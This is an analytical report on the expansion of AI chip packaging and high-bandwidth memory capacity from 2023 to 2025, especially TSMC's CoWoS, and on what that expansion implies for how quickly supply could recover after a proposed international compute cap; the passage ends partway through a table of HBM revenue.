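# How Fast AI Chip Supply Grew from 2023 to 2025, and What That Says About Expansion After a Compute Cap

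## The AI chip supply chain, the demand shock and compute caps

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors for training and running AI models. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known examples. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, orders for these chips exceeded what the industry could deliver, and manufacturers spent the next three years adding capacity.

Some researchers have proposed an international compute cap, an agreed limit on AI computing. If governments adopted a cap and it later collapsed, the time other countries had to react to one that raced ahead would depend partly on how fast chip production could grow. The expansion from 2023 to 2025 provides some evidence of that speed.

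No compute cap has ever been in force, so nobody has observed how AI chip supply expands after one. The closest case on record is 2023 to 2025, when orders for AI chips rose suddenly at a handful of firms that would also supply any expansion after a cap. Their earnings calls and analysts' estimates show in fair detail how they responded. Applying this evidence to the period after a cap is still an inference, and the two situations differ in ways that could raise or lower a forecast.

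### From wafer to server

Nvidia designs its accelerators but owns no chip factories. A single accelerator therefore passes through several companies before it reaches a data centre.

Production begins with a logic wafer, a 300 mm silicon disc on which a fab (a wafer plant) forms the computing circuits. Each wafer holds dozens of usable accelerator dies, the rectangles of silicon that become chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, made most AI chips of the period with its 5 nm family of processes. "5 nm" names a manufacturing generation, or node; TSMC's 3 nm family was the only newer one in volume use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts TSMC's share of world capacity at these nodes at roughly 90% in its *Methodology*. Samsung also makes advanced wafers, and Intel is trying to expand its business of making chips for other companies, according to *Artificial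 Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

The computing die works only as fast as data reaches it, so designers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. HBM is made by stacking several dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States are the only large producers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, puts the market share of the largest of the three at about 57%.

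The next stage joins logic and memory. TSMC does this with a process called CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), which *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes. TSMC first makes an interposer, a silicon wafer with wiring but no transistors. It etches holes partway through the silicon, fills them with copper and lays more wiring on top. Machines then set tested logic dies and HBM stacks on the interposer, and an oven melts the solder that connects them. TSMC fills the gaps with resin, turns the wafer over and grinds it down to about a tenth of a millimetre, which exposes the copper on the underside. It then cuts the wafer into packages and mounts each one on a substrate that links it to a circuit board.

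*Artificial Intelligence* attributes about 90% of advanced packaging to TSMC. Other firms, including the packaging specialists ASE and Amkor, had competing processes in 2023, but Patel and colleagues point out that ASE and Amkor had to buy their interposers or equivalent parts from a foundry.

Testing and assembly come last. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that assemble, test and package its final products, which include complete servers. The whole process takes months. Epoch AI assumes that a logic wafer leaves the fab about ten weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before it ships. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips go through the same main stages.

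### Why the scarcest stage sets output

An accelerator needs memory, and a memory stack needs a package to sit in, so the number of finished chips equals the smallest number that any one stage can support. The stage that sets this limit is the binding stage.

To find it, an analyst converts each stage's capacity into chips. For packaging, the conversion is wafers × packages per wafer × the share of packages that pass testing. The invented figures below show how the comparison works.

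| Stage | Monthly capacity | Conversion | Chips supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 6,000 wafers | 40 good dies per wafer, one per chip | 240,000 |
| HBM | 900,000 stacks | 6 stacks per chip | 150,000 |
| CoWoS | 5,000 wafers | 20 good packages per wafer | 100,000 |
| Testing and assembly | 180,000 chips | none needed | 180,000 |

This industry ships 100,000 chips a month. Doubling its supply of logic wafers would leave output unchanged and add to a stock of spare dies. If it doubled packaging instead, output would rise to 150,000, because memory supply would then limit production. Doubling output to 200,000 would require twice the packaging, a third more memory and about a ninth more testing and assembly, but no increase in logic wafers.

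Treating the growth of one stage as the growth of AI chip supply risks a large error, because the stages can differ widely, as they did in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply that year, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Phones, PCs and other products used most of the remaining logic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) argues that an AI chip designer short of logic wafers could outbid a phone maker for them. There were few other customers to outbid for packaging and memory.

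### The demand shock

Cloud companies and AI developers wanted more accelerators than anyone had planned to make. By mid-2023, Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Marvell and Amazon were all asking TSMC for more CoWoS capacity, Patel and colleagues reported. TSMC was then in a downturn. In *Q1 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), held in April, its executives described customers working through excess stock and forecast a fall in annual revenue. C. C. Wei, the chief executive, mentioned AI only as an "incremental upside". The forecast had worsened by July. In *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), TSMC expected revenue to fall by around 10% and steered its capital spending towards the lower end of a range of $32 billion to $36 billion. Server AI processors made up about 6% of its revenue. TSMC expected that business to grow by nearly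 50% a year for five years, but with idle lines it had little commercial reason to build packaging capacity far ahead of orders. In remarks quoted by Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, Wei said that wafer production could keep up with AI demand but CoWoS could not. By then, TSMC was placing rush orders for equipment to fill a new packaging plant.

### Measuring a ramp

The ramp rate is the growth of capacity or output over a stated period. Let K1 be capacity at the start and K2 capacity at the end. The yearly multiple g is then

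g = (K2 / K1)^(12 / months)

and the time capacity takes to double, if it keeps growing at that rate, is

doubling time = 12 ln 2 / ln g months,

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693.

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relies on industry reports. These put capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers per month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. The midpoints are 14,500, 37,500 and 70,000. Over the full 24 months, the annual growth factor is g = (70,000 / 14,500)^(12/24), or about 2.2, and the doubling time is 10.6 months.

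TSMC's capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, so proportional growth slowed. Absolute growth sped up, with 23,000 wafers per month of capacity added in the first year and 32,500 in the second. These two measures lead to different forecasts. Starting from 70,000 wafers per month, another year at the average annual multiple of 2.2 would give about 154,000, while another year at the average annual increase of 27,750 would give about 98,000.

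A multiple makes sense when existing capacity helps to create more, for instance because experienced engineers train new ones, while an increment makes sense when something outside the plant sets the pace, such as the number of machines that toolmakers can deliver. The increment, which forecasters sometimes choose as the cautious option, would predict the faster recovery if a cap left little capacity. With these figures, that happens below about 23,000 wafers per month. From 10,000, for example, the multiple would predict 22,000 a year later and the increment almost 38,000. These projections are based on commercial data, and it is unknown whether either pattern would hold after a cap.

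Capacity also differs from output. "Wafers per month" measures how much a line can process, and a year-end figure applies only to the end of the year. Multiplying the end-2024 midpoint by twelve gives 450,000 wafers. If capacity rose steadily through 2024, the line could have processed only about 312,000, so the first figure is more than 40% too high. Lines can also stand partly idle. TSMC blamed lower utilisation for its falling margins in early 2023, while its CoWoS lines could not meet demand.

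Chips also change between generations. Nvidia's H100 carries 80 GB of HBM and its later B300 carries 288 GB, enough for more than three H100s. Wafers, chips and computing power can therefore grow at different rates, so readers need to know which one an estimate measures. Computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, with one unit equal to the speed of one H100.

### What a compute cap would limit

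A compute cap can limit the size of training runs, the chips someone holds or the chips factories make. The most detailed recent proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers believe that superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. No government has adopted the treaty, and the paper describes its thresholds as best guesses.

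The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to report the run in advance, get approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and use training methods from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would cover post-training, the further training of a model after its initial run. This limit would stop developers from substantially improving models that already existed when the agreement took effect.

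The drafters calculate that sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. The ban would have applied to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. The cap would thus be well below the largest training runs of its time.

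The draft would also require any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to be in a declared facility open to monitoring. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site. Inspectors would track new chips from HBM and logic fabrication through to installation. Factories that accepted monitoring could keep producing, but the coalition could limit their yearly output to lengthen breakout time, which is how long a country leaving the agreement would need to build what the agreement forbids.

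A forecast has to account for the kind of cap, because each would affect the chip industry differently. Under a cap on training alone, companies could still buy chips to run existing models, so production would probably start from a high level if the cap collapsed. A strict limit on production could idle factory lines and shrink the trained workforce. MIRI's draft would also restrict research into better AI chips and ways of making them, so a recovering industry might begin with old designs. These are inferences from the text of a proposal.

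### The period as a natural experiment

The years after ChatGPT's release are a reasonably good natural experiment, meaning that an event outside researchers' control sharply changed one condition and they can study what followed. The surge in demand came from a software product, and TSMC's cautious spending in the first half of 2023 suggests that much of the later growth in packaging was a response to that surge. Some growth would have come anyway, because TSMC had already included some AI demand in its long-term plans. The surge also reached logic, memory and packaging together, so researchers can compare how quickly each stage responded.

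In a true experiment, researchers would create a demand surge in some of several similar industries, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest while holding everything else constant. The world has only one advanced chip industry, which went through one surge, so nobody can observe how much capacity it would have added without ChatGPT.

The slump in phones and PCs probably made it easier for AI chip designers to get logic wafers in 2023. In December 2024 the United States restricted HBM sales to China, which left more memory for American designers. New export rules in April 2025 left Nvidia with between 600,000 and 700,000 unsold H20 chips, by Epoch AI's estimate. Those chips had already used wafers, memory and packaging, so sales figures for that period understate production.

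The record also shows what companies chose to build, which may be less than they could have built. Customers took on part of the risk. NVIDIA, for example, says that in periods of growth it may order earlier than usual, pay premiums or put down deposits to secure supply. But a chipmaker that expands too far is still left with expensive empty plants. After a cap collapsed, a government might pay for expansion regardless of expected profit, but a private company might hold back for fear that the cap would return.

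## Estimating the growth of TSMC's packaging capacity

Packaging is a sensible place to start measuring because it was the stage that could not keep up with AI demand in 2023. TSMC does not publish its capacity figures. At a trade show in September 2024, Jun He, its vice president for advanced packaging, joked that he had left numbers out of his slides because customers complained so often about shortages, according to *TSMC Plans Rapid CoWoS Expansion Through 2026 in Response to Client Demand* (2024) from the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce.

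Most published figures come from equipment makers, who know which machines TSMC has ordered, and from bank analysts. Taiwanese newspapers print the figures and other outlets repeat them. The equipment makers and analysts know more about TSMC's plans than about what its production lines achieved. A researcher can still build a usable series by choosing one figure for each year-end, calculating growth from the whole range of reports, and comparing the result with TSMC's public statements.

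### A series of year-end figures

Epoch AI's ranges for the ends of 2023, 2024 and 2025 form the core of the series. The 2023 range is the least certain. In mid-2023, Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Nvidia GPUs Consume Lion's Share of TSMC's CoWoS Capacity* cited DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication with its own research arm, for a capacity of 8,000 wafers per month and a plan to reach 11,000 by December. TSMC seems to have beaten that plan. Late in the year, Wccftech's *TSMC Boosts AI Packaging Capacity To 15,000 Wafers Per Month Says Report* said capacity had already reached 15,000. TechPowerUp (2024) reported an estimate that capacity would grow by 150% in 2024 to nearly 40,000, which implies about 16,000 at the start of the year. Epoch AI's range of 13,000 to 16,000 is therefore a better choice for the end of 2023 than 11,000.

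TVBS News, a Taiwanese broadcaster, put 2022 capacity at roughly 10,000 wafers per month and expected it to exceed 130,000 to 140,000 in 2026. TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026) reports that Mizuho Securities raised its 2026 forecast from 120,000 to 140,000 in July 2026. *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 東方財富網, reports that equipment makers described a 2027 target of about 200,000, which they thought conservative, and that some in the market hoped for 240,000 to 260,000.

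| End of year | Wafers per month | Midpoint used | Multiple of previous year | Added in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 10,000 | 10,000 | | |
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | 14,500 | 1.5 | 4,500 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 37,500 | 2.6 | 23,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 70,000 | 1.9 | 32,500 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 130,000–140,000 | 135,000 | 1.9 | 65,000 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 200,000 or more | 200,000 | 1.5 | 65,000 |

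The 2022 row lists a capacity of 10,000, but the mid-2023 figure is 8,000. Unless TSMC removed equipment, at least one of these figures is wrong or counts something different.

Epoch AI's anchor for the end of 2026 is 90,000 to 110,000 wafers per month, but newer reports give higher figures. Keeping the old anchor would cut the capacity added in 2026 from 65,000 wafers per month to 30,000 and make the expansion look as if it had levelled off.

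### Growth rates and their margins

The doubling time of 10.6 months is calculated from the midpoints of the year-end estimates. The slowest growth consistent with those estimates is the lowest figure for one year-end divided by the highest for the year-end before, and the fastest is the highest divided by the lowest. Capacity could therefore have multiplied by anywhere from 2.2 (35,000 / 16,000) to 3.1 (40,000 / 13,000) in 2024, and by 1.6 to 2.1 in 2025.

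The two-year growth rate is more certain than the rate for either single year because it doesn't depend on the end-2024 figure. If true capacity at that date was higher than 37,500, growth was faster in 2024 and slower in 2025 by the same proportion. Over both years, capacity grew by a factor of 4.1 to 5.8, doubling every 9.5 to 11.9 months. The evidence doesn't support an estimate more precise than "about 11 months." Starting from the superseded 2023 figure of 11,000 would shorten the doubling time to nine months.

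Average capacity, which determines a year's output, grew about 2.1-fold, from 26,000 wafers per month in 2024 to 53,750 in 2025, if capacity rose linearly between year-ends, as Epoch AI assumes. This figure falls between the two year-end multiples because each year's average depends on capacity at both the start and end of that year.

Epoch AI provides a partial check by estimating how many wafers customers used. It estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, or 53.4% of supply, and 377,000 in 2025, or 58.5%. These figures imply a total supply of about 350,000 wafers in 2024 and 644,000 in 2025. The 2025 total agrees with the straight-line average of 645,000. The 2024 total is higher than the straight-line average of 312,000, and using it would reduce growth between the two years from about 2.1 times to 1.8 times. JP Morgan's separate estimate of Nvidia's 2024 use, 192,000 wafers,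 is close to Epoch AI's. A fair estimate of average growth is therefore 1.8 to 2.1 times.

The 2026 forecasts also allow a first test of the two ways of projecting growth. Assuming the same increase each year gave a projection of 98,000 wafers per month, while assuming the same growth multiple each year gave 154,000. The current estimate is 135,000, which is closer to the second projection. If the estimate is right, TSMC added twice as much monthly capacity in 2026 as in 2025, so the limit on yearly additions in earlier years was not fixed. However, one more year of data cannot show that growth is generally proportional to existing capacity, especially when starting from a much smaller base.

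### Checking the series against TSMC's statements

TSMC does publish growth rates. In May 2024 it said that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 60% a year until at least 2026 (Shilov, 2024, *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026*). In September Jun He put growth at over 50% a year from 2022 to 2026. By May 2025 the company had raised its 2022–2026 figure to 80% a year (Taipei Times, 2025).

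Each rate, combined with a capacity figure for 2026, implies a figure for 2022:

2022 capacity = 2026 capacity / (1 + yearly growth rate)^4

| TSMC's stated rate, 2022 to 2026 | Total growth | 2022 capacity if 2026 is 135,000 |
|---|---|---|
| over 50% | 5.1 times | below 26,700 |
| over 60% | 6.6 times | below 20,600 |
| 80% | 10.5 times | 12,900 |

The first two results are far above 10,000 and also above the 14,500 estimated for the end of 2023. They are consistent with the series because "over 50%" is only a minimum. But an analyst who treated those rates as estimates would have badly underestimated how fast TSMC was expanding.

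The test works better with the 2026 capacity that people expected when TSMC made the 80% statement. A few months earlier, in January 2025, SemiMedia reported a projection of 90,000 to 110,000 wafers per month for 2026. Dividing the midpoint of 100,000 by 10.5 gives a 2022 base of 9,500, close to the 10,000 that TVBS News reported. TSMC has since extended the statement to 2027. OCAC News (2026) quotes Cliff Hou, the company's deputy co-chief operating officer, as expecting growth of more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. Five years at 80% multiplies capacity by 18.9, so 200,000 wafers per month in 2027 implies a 2022 base of at most 10,600. The series is therefore consistent with the company's recent statements.

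TSMC's rate fell from 60% to 50% between May and September 2024 even though its plans were growing, probably because the two rates start from different years. Shilov wrote that capacity would more than quadruple from its 2023 level. Three years of 60% growth would multiply capacity by 4.1, from 14,500 in 2023 to about 59,000 at the end of 2026. Measured from 10,000 in 2022, reaching the same 59,000 takes growth of only 56% a year, because that average includes 2023, when growth was slow. Any average that starts in 2022 therefore understates how fast TSMC expanded once it had decided to.

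Statements about doubling are less precise. TSMC said on its October 2024 earnings call that capacity would double in both 2024 and 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient* (2024). Doubling twice from 14,500 would give 58,000, which is below the whole range for the end of 2025. In August 2026, Jun He said that capacity had nearly doubled each year for three years, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). This matches the series, which grows sevenfold from the end of 2022 to the end of 2025, or by a factor of 1.9 a year, although that annual average hides the jump in 2024.

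### How well forecasters did

The first forecasts after the demand shock were much too low. In mid-2023, two Tom's Hardware articles cited DIGITIMES on TSMC's planned capacity for the end of 2024. One gave about 20,000 wafers per month, and the other, *TSMC Accelerates Expansion of Advanced Packaging Facilities*, gave 14,500 to 16,600. By August, JPMorgan's analysts expected 28,000 to 30,000, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Surges at TSMC* (2023). In November, the Taiwanese newspaper group UDN reported a target of 35,000, as cited in TrendForce's *TSMC's CoWoS Demand Surges from NVIDIA, Apple, AMD, Broadcom, Marvell* (2023). In March 2024, the financial site MoneyDJ reported that capacity might exceed 40,000, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Sensing Increased Orders Again, CoWoS Production Capacity Surges* (2024).

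| Date of forecast | Forecast for end of 2024 | 37,500 divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 (DIGITIMES) | 14,500–16,600 | 2.4 |
| Mid-2023 (DIGITIMES) | about 20,000 | 1.9 |
| August 2023 (JPMorgan) | 28,000–30,000 | 1.3 |
| November 2023 (UDN) | 35,000 | 1.1 |
| March 2024 (MoneyDJ) | over 40,000 | 0.9 |

The "outcome" in this table comes from the same kind of source as the forecasts, so the later forecasts may look more accurate than they were. Chip sales give some independent support for the outcome figures. Epoch AI estimates from sales and inventories that the four largest designers used 98% of CoWoS supply in the last quarter of 2024. On the straight-line series, that share is about 35,000 wafers per month, so capacity well below that level would not have been enough to make the chips. This depends on Epoch AI's estimates of how many packages fit on a wafer.

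TSMC had time to change its plans, which helps explain why early estimates missed. Tom's Hardware reported that packaging tools took three to six months to arrive in 2023. In March 2024, MoneyDJ described orders due for delivery in the fourth quarter, in time to raise that year's final figure. A report from June 2023 could only describe what TSMC intended to buy at the time.

Forecasts for the end of 2025 were more accurate. Those published between August 2024 and February 2025 ranged from 60,000 to 80,000 wafers per month, all within about a sixth of 70,000. Forecasts for later years were again less accurate. In August 2024, *TSMC to see CoWoS production capacity reach 60,000 wafers in 2025* (Chen and Shen) reported an expectation of only 70,000 to 80,000 for 2026, little more than half the current estimate. In February 2025, industry sources in SemiMedia's *TSMC's CoWoS capacity to reach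 75,000 wafers/month by end-2025* (2025) still did not expect 150,000 until 2028 or 2029, but TSMC now looks likely to pass that level in 2027. MoneyDJ's sources were much more accurate in October 2024, when they suggested that 2026 capacity could reach 140,000 to 150,000.

The 2023 forecasts needed doubling, but this doesn't justify doubling today's forecast of 200,000 for 2027, because the 2023 forecasts were made before TSMC had accepted how large the demand was. By August 2026 Jun He thought supply was "very close" to meeting demand, which would weaken the case for another upward revision. But a month earlier TSMC's chief executive had called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*), and in late October Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* described capacity as still strained.

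Slow equipment deliveries could also hold TSMC back. In July it had not yet divided its orders among equipment makers, whose machines took at least seven to nine months to deliver. A working range of 170,000 to 260,000 for the end of 2027 seems reasonable. The low end allows for a shortfall of about 15%, in line with the errors for 2025, and the high end is the market's most optimistic figure.

Forecasts made just after a compute cap collapsed might repeat the errors of mid-2023. If suppliers again planned cautiously at first because they did not yet trust the demand, their plans would be a poor guide to capacity 18 months later. This is an inference from one episode. Suppliers who feared a new cap might also not carry out even modest plans.

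### Plans, repeated rumours and other firms' capacity

The most common mistake is to record planned capacity as capacity that was built. Epoch AI's range for the end of 2025, 65,000 to 75,000, is identical to the projection that SemiMedia reported in January of that year, so the range alone does not show what TSMC built. Reports from 2026 that look back on 2025 give about 70,000, which is better evidence for the range. A report's verb tense can also mislead. The July 2026 item in 東方財富網 describes capacity for the end of 2026 as having finally broken through 130,000, five months before that date. For each figure, an analyst should record when it was published and which date it describes, and should replace it once a later report looks back on that date.

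Several outlets can also repeat the same rumour. Tom's Hardware reported UDN's figure of 35,000 on the day UDN published it, in *TSMC Boosts CoWoS Production 20% to Meet Surging Demand*. TrendForce summarised it too, so a reader would find three publications that agree but rely on one report. The 2027 target has the same problem. The item in 東方財富網 credits DIGITIMES, whose article from the same day, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026), attributed the number to "market chatter". Averaging such reports gives extra weight to whichever rumour spread furthest, so it is better to trace each number to its origin and count it once.

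Some estimates include packaging firms other than TSMC. In August 2024 DIGITIMES forecast that by the end of 2025 TSMC would have capacity for over 65,000 wafers per month, and ASE and Amkor together 17,000. The combined 82,000 is a reasonable estimate for the whole industry, of which ASE and Amkor would have about a fifth. But comparing it with the 2024 figure of 37,500, which covers TSMC alone, overstates growth at 2.2 times. On the same forecast, TSMC's own capacity would grow about 1.7 times.

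Outside capacity is hard to add up because several of these firms perform only one step of the process. In 2023 JPMorgan expected UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, to produce 5,000 to 6,000 interposer wafers a month by the second half of 2024. Amkor would place chips on the interposers, and ASE would attach the result to substrates. Three firms that can each process 5,000 wafers a month could therefore amount to one complete line of 5,000. TSMC also sends some of its own substrate work to SPIL, a subsidiary of ASE, so the same wafer could count towards both companies' totals. JPMorgan also doubted that the outside lines would handle the newest products, and thought they might concentrate on older chips such as Nvidia's A100.

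It would also be wrong to leave these firms out of a forecast of worldwide supply. DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts shipments of 26 million high-end data-centre accelerators in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8% of them and other firms packaging the remaining 3.7 million or so. Counting chips therefore requires the industry total, although TSMC's capacity is the right series for measuring how fast one experienced manufacturer expanded.

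### CoWoS-S, CoWoS-L and yield

"CoWoS capacity" covers more than one process. CoWoS-S, the older version, uses a single piece of silicon as the interposer under the dies. CoWoS-L uses small silicon bridges set in moulded resin, which makes larger packages practical. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, use CoWoS-L, and DIGITIMES expected CoWoS-L to become TSMC's main version from the fourth quarter of 2025.

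During such a change, total capacity can grow while the newest chips remain short of packaging. Epoch AI cites industry reports that stocks of CoWoS-S built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L remained in short supply. The change also distorts estimates based on revenue. Epoch AI prices a CoWoS-S wafer at $12,000 and a CoWoS-L wafer at $17,000, so switching an entire line from CoWoS-S to CoWoS-L would raise that line's revenue by 42% with no increase in wafers.

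Yield is the share of packages that work. Epoch AI puts it at 95% to 99% for CoWoS-S. CoWoS-L's yield started lower, but a change to one of its masks, the patterns used to print circuits, solved the main problem by late 2024. *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (Chang and Chao, 2026) reports that by May 2026 TSMC was claiming yields above 98% for its largest packages in production. It also mentions reports of about 90% for EMIB-T, a rival process from Intel.

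Raising yield from 90% to 98% would increase the output of good packages by 9% without new machines. TSMC has already made nearly all the yield gains it can, so future growth has to come from more wafers. A failed package also wastes the logic dies and memory stacks inside it. A factory restarting after a cap, with new staff or an unfamiliar process, might start with a lower yield and so waste scarce memory, although nobody has tested this.

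### Converting wafers into packages

The largest correction is for package size. Chip designers measure packages in reticles, and one reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in a single exposure. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* gives this as about 830 mm² and says that CoWoS-S interposers grew from 1 to 3.3 reticles in a decade. In 2026 TSMC was producing 5.5-reticle packages, and it plans to make a 14-reticle package with room for 20 HBM stacks in 2028.

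The number of packages per wafer is the number of interposers that fit on a 300 mm wafer. Each interposer's area is the package's size in reticles multiplied by 830 mm². The results below assume square interposers in a regular grid and an unusable rim of 3 mm, which is what Epoch AI assumes for logic wafers.

| Interposer size | Area | Length of side | Number per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 reticles | 2,739 mm² | 52 mm | 16 |
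| 5.5 reticles | 4,565 mm² | 68 mm | 9 |
| 14 reticles | 11,620 mm² | 108 mm | 2 |

The number of interposers per wafer falls faster than their area rises, because larger squares leave more unused space near the edge of a round wafer. Real interposers are often rectangular, and a staggered layout can fit one more interposer at the larger sizes, so the true counts will differ somewhat. This wasted space is one reason packaging firms are interested in replacing round wafers with rectangular panels.

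The last step is to multiply by capacity and yield. Suppose that TSMC used all 70,000 wafers per month at the end of 2025 for 3.3-reticle packages, with a yield of 97%:

70,000 × 16 × 0.97 = about 1.09 million packages a month

Suppose that a year later it used all 135,000 for 5.5-reticle packages, with a yield of 98%:

135,000 × 9 × 0.98 = about 1.19 million packages a month

Wafer capacity nearly doubles in this example, but the number of packages rises by only 10%. The actual increase in average package size was smaller, since TSMC made a mixture of sizes in both years. Larger packages also hold more silicon and memory, so total computing power can grow faster than the number of packages. Still, treating wafer growth as growth in the number of chips gives an overestimate whenever packages are getting larger.

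A cruder error is to count chips per logic wafer instead of per CoWoS wafer. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Adds Advanced Packaging Capacity to Meet Nvidia Demands* (2023) calculated that an extra 10,000 CoWoS wafers would yield about 600,000 of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, at roughly 60 per wafer. That is about how many computing dies fit on a logic wafer, but a CoWoS wafer is divided into interposers, which must also hold the memory. The H100's die covers about 814 mm² and each of its five HBM stacks about 121 mm², a total of about 1,419 mm². Even with no gaps and no wasted edge, fewer than 50 interposers of that size would fit on a wafer, so the extra capacity could not have produced even 500,000 chips.

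The forecasts for 2027 can be used to check the whole conversion. If TSMC packages 85.8% of the 26 million accelerators forecast, it will package about 22.3 million. Capacity that rises steadily from 135,000 to 200,000 wafers per month can process about 2.01 million wafers over the year. That is 11 packages per wafer, which is between the 9 and the 16 calculated above and plausible for a mixture of sizes. The shipment forecast and the 200,000 both come from DIGITIMES, so the agreement shows that its figures are consistent with each other but not that they are correct.

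If manufacturers restarted with older designs after a cap, the smaller packages would instead raise the chip count. A line of 10,000 wafers per month could make about 155,000 packages of 3.3 reticles or 88,000 of 5.5 reticles. Each smaller package would have less computing power and memory, so a forecast of recovery has to account for the design as well as the number of wafers.

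## Estimating the growth of high-bandwidth memory output

Extra packaging capacity leads to more accelerators only if HBM output keeps up. Analysts measure that output by revenue, by bits shipped (total storage capacity), or by the number of wafers per month that producers can turn into HBM. In 2025, revenue grew by a factor of about 1.9 and one forecast was for bits shipped to double, but producers' plans implied that wafer capacity would grow by a factor of only 1.4.

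Revenue rises with prices even if factories ship no more memory. Bits per wafer change with yield and the design of the memory die. The number of stacks depends on how many dies go into each one. For example, 1,200 good dies make 150 stacks of eight or 100 stacks of twelve, with the same total bits.

### How producers make HBM

To make HBM, a producer first forms memory circuits on a wafer, as for ordinary DRAM. It then adds through-silicon vias (TSVs), metal-filled holes like those in a CoWoS interposer, to carry signals through the stack. After thinning the wafers and cutting out the dies, the producer bonds 8 or 12 of them onto a base die, which connects the stack to the processor. For HBM4, the generation that entered volume production in 2026, Samsung makes the base die on a 4 nm logic process, so the newest memory also uses some advanced logic capacity.

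Taller stacks are harder to make. If each die bonded successfully 97% of the time (an invented figure), 78% of 8-high stacks would work, but only 69% of 12-high stacks. In May 2024, TrendForce (2024) put actual HBM yields at about 50% to 60%.

HBM also needs more silicon per bit. TrendForce estimated in *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%* (Wu, 2024) that an HBM die was 35% to 45% larger than a same-capacity die of DDR5, the standard memory for PCs and servers, and that its yield was 20% to 30% lower. At the midpoints, an HBM wafer provides 0.75 / 1.4, or about 54%, of the working bits of a DDR5 wafer, so a producer that converts a line from DDR5 to HBM loses almost half of that line's bit output.

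Wu put the time from starting a wafer to finishing the package at more than two quarters, so memory from capacity added in December reaches customers around the middle of the following year.

In the last step, qualification, the customer tests samples and decides whether to accept the product. According to Wu, buyers had placed most of their 2024 orders by March of that year and could cancel only if the memory failed these tests.

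### Revenue divided by market share

HBM producers do not consistently publish separate HBM revenue, so Epoch AI estimates the size of the market from one supplier at a time:

global HBM revenue = supplier's HBM revenue / supplier's share of the HBM market

SK Hynix's HBM revenue is its DRAM revenue multiplied by HBM's share of that revenue, which the company put at roughly 30% in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth. Dividing the result by SK Hynix's share of the HBM market, which comes from Counterpoint Research, gives an estimate of the global market. To use invented figures, a supplier that earns $10 billion from DRAM, 40% of it from HBM, and holds 55% of the HBM market implies a global market of $4 billion / 0.55, or $7.3 billion. If its true share were 50%, the market would be $8 billion, and at 60% it would be $6.7 billion.

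Dividing Micron's HBM revenue by its market share gives a second estimate of the global market, but only if the share is up to date. Micron reported just over $1 billion in HBM revenue for its second fiscal quarter of 2025 and nearly $2 billion two quarters later. A fixed share of 15% would put the global market at $6.7 billion and then $13.3 billion. Epoch AI's estimates for roughly the same quarters are $6.5 billion and $9.5 billion. The second estimate is much lower than the fixed-share figure because Micron was gaining share from its rivals.

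For each quarter, Epoch AI uses data from the more informative supplier, and it checks the results against yearly totals. Micron has estimated the high-bandwidth memory market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025.

| Quarter | HBM revenue | Change on previous quarter | Multiple of a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | $2.5 billion | | |
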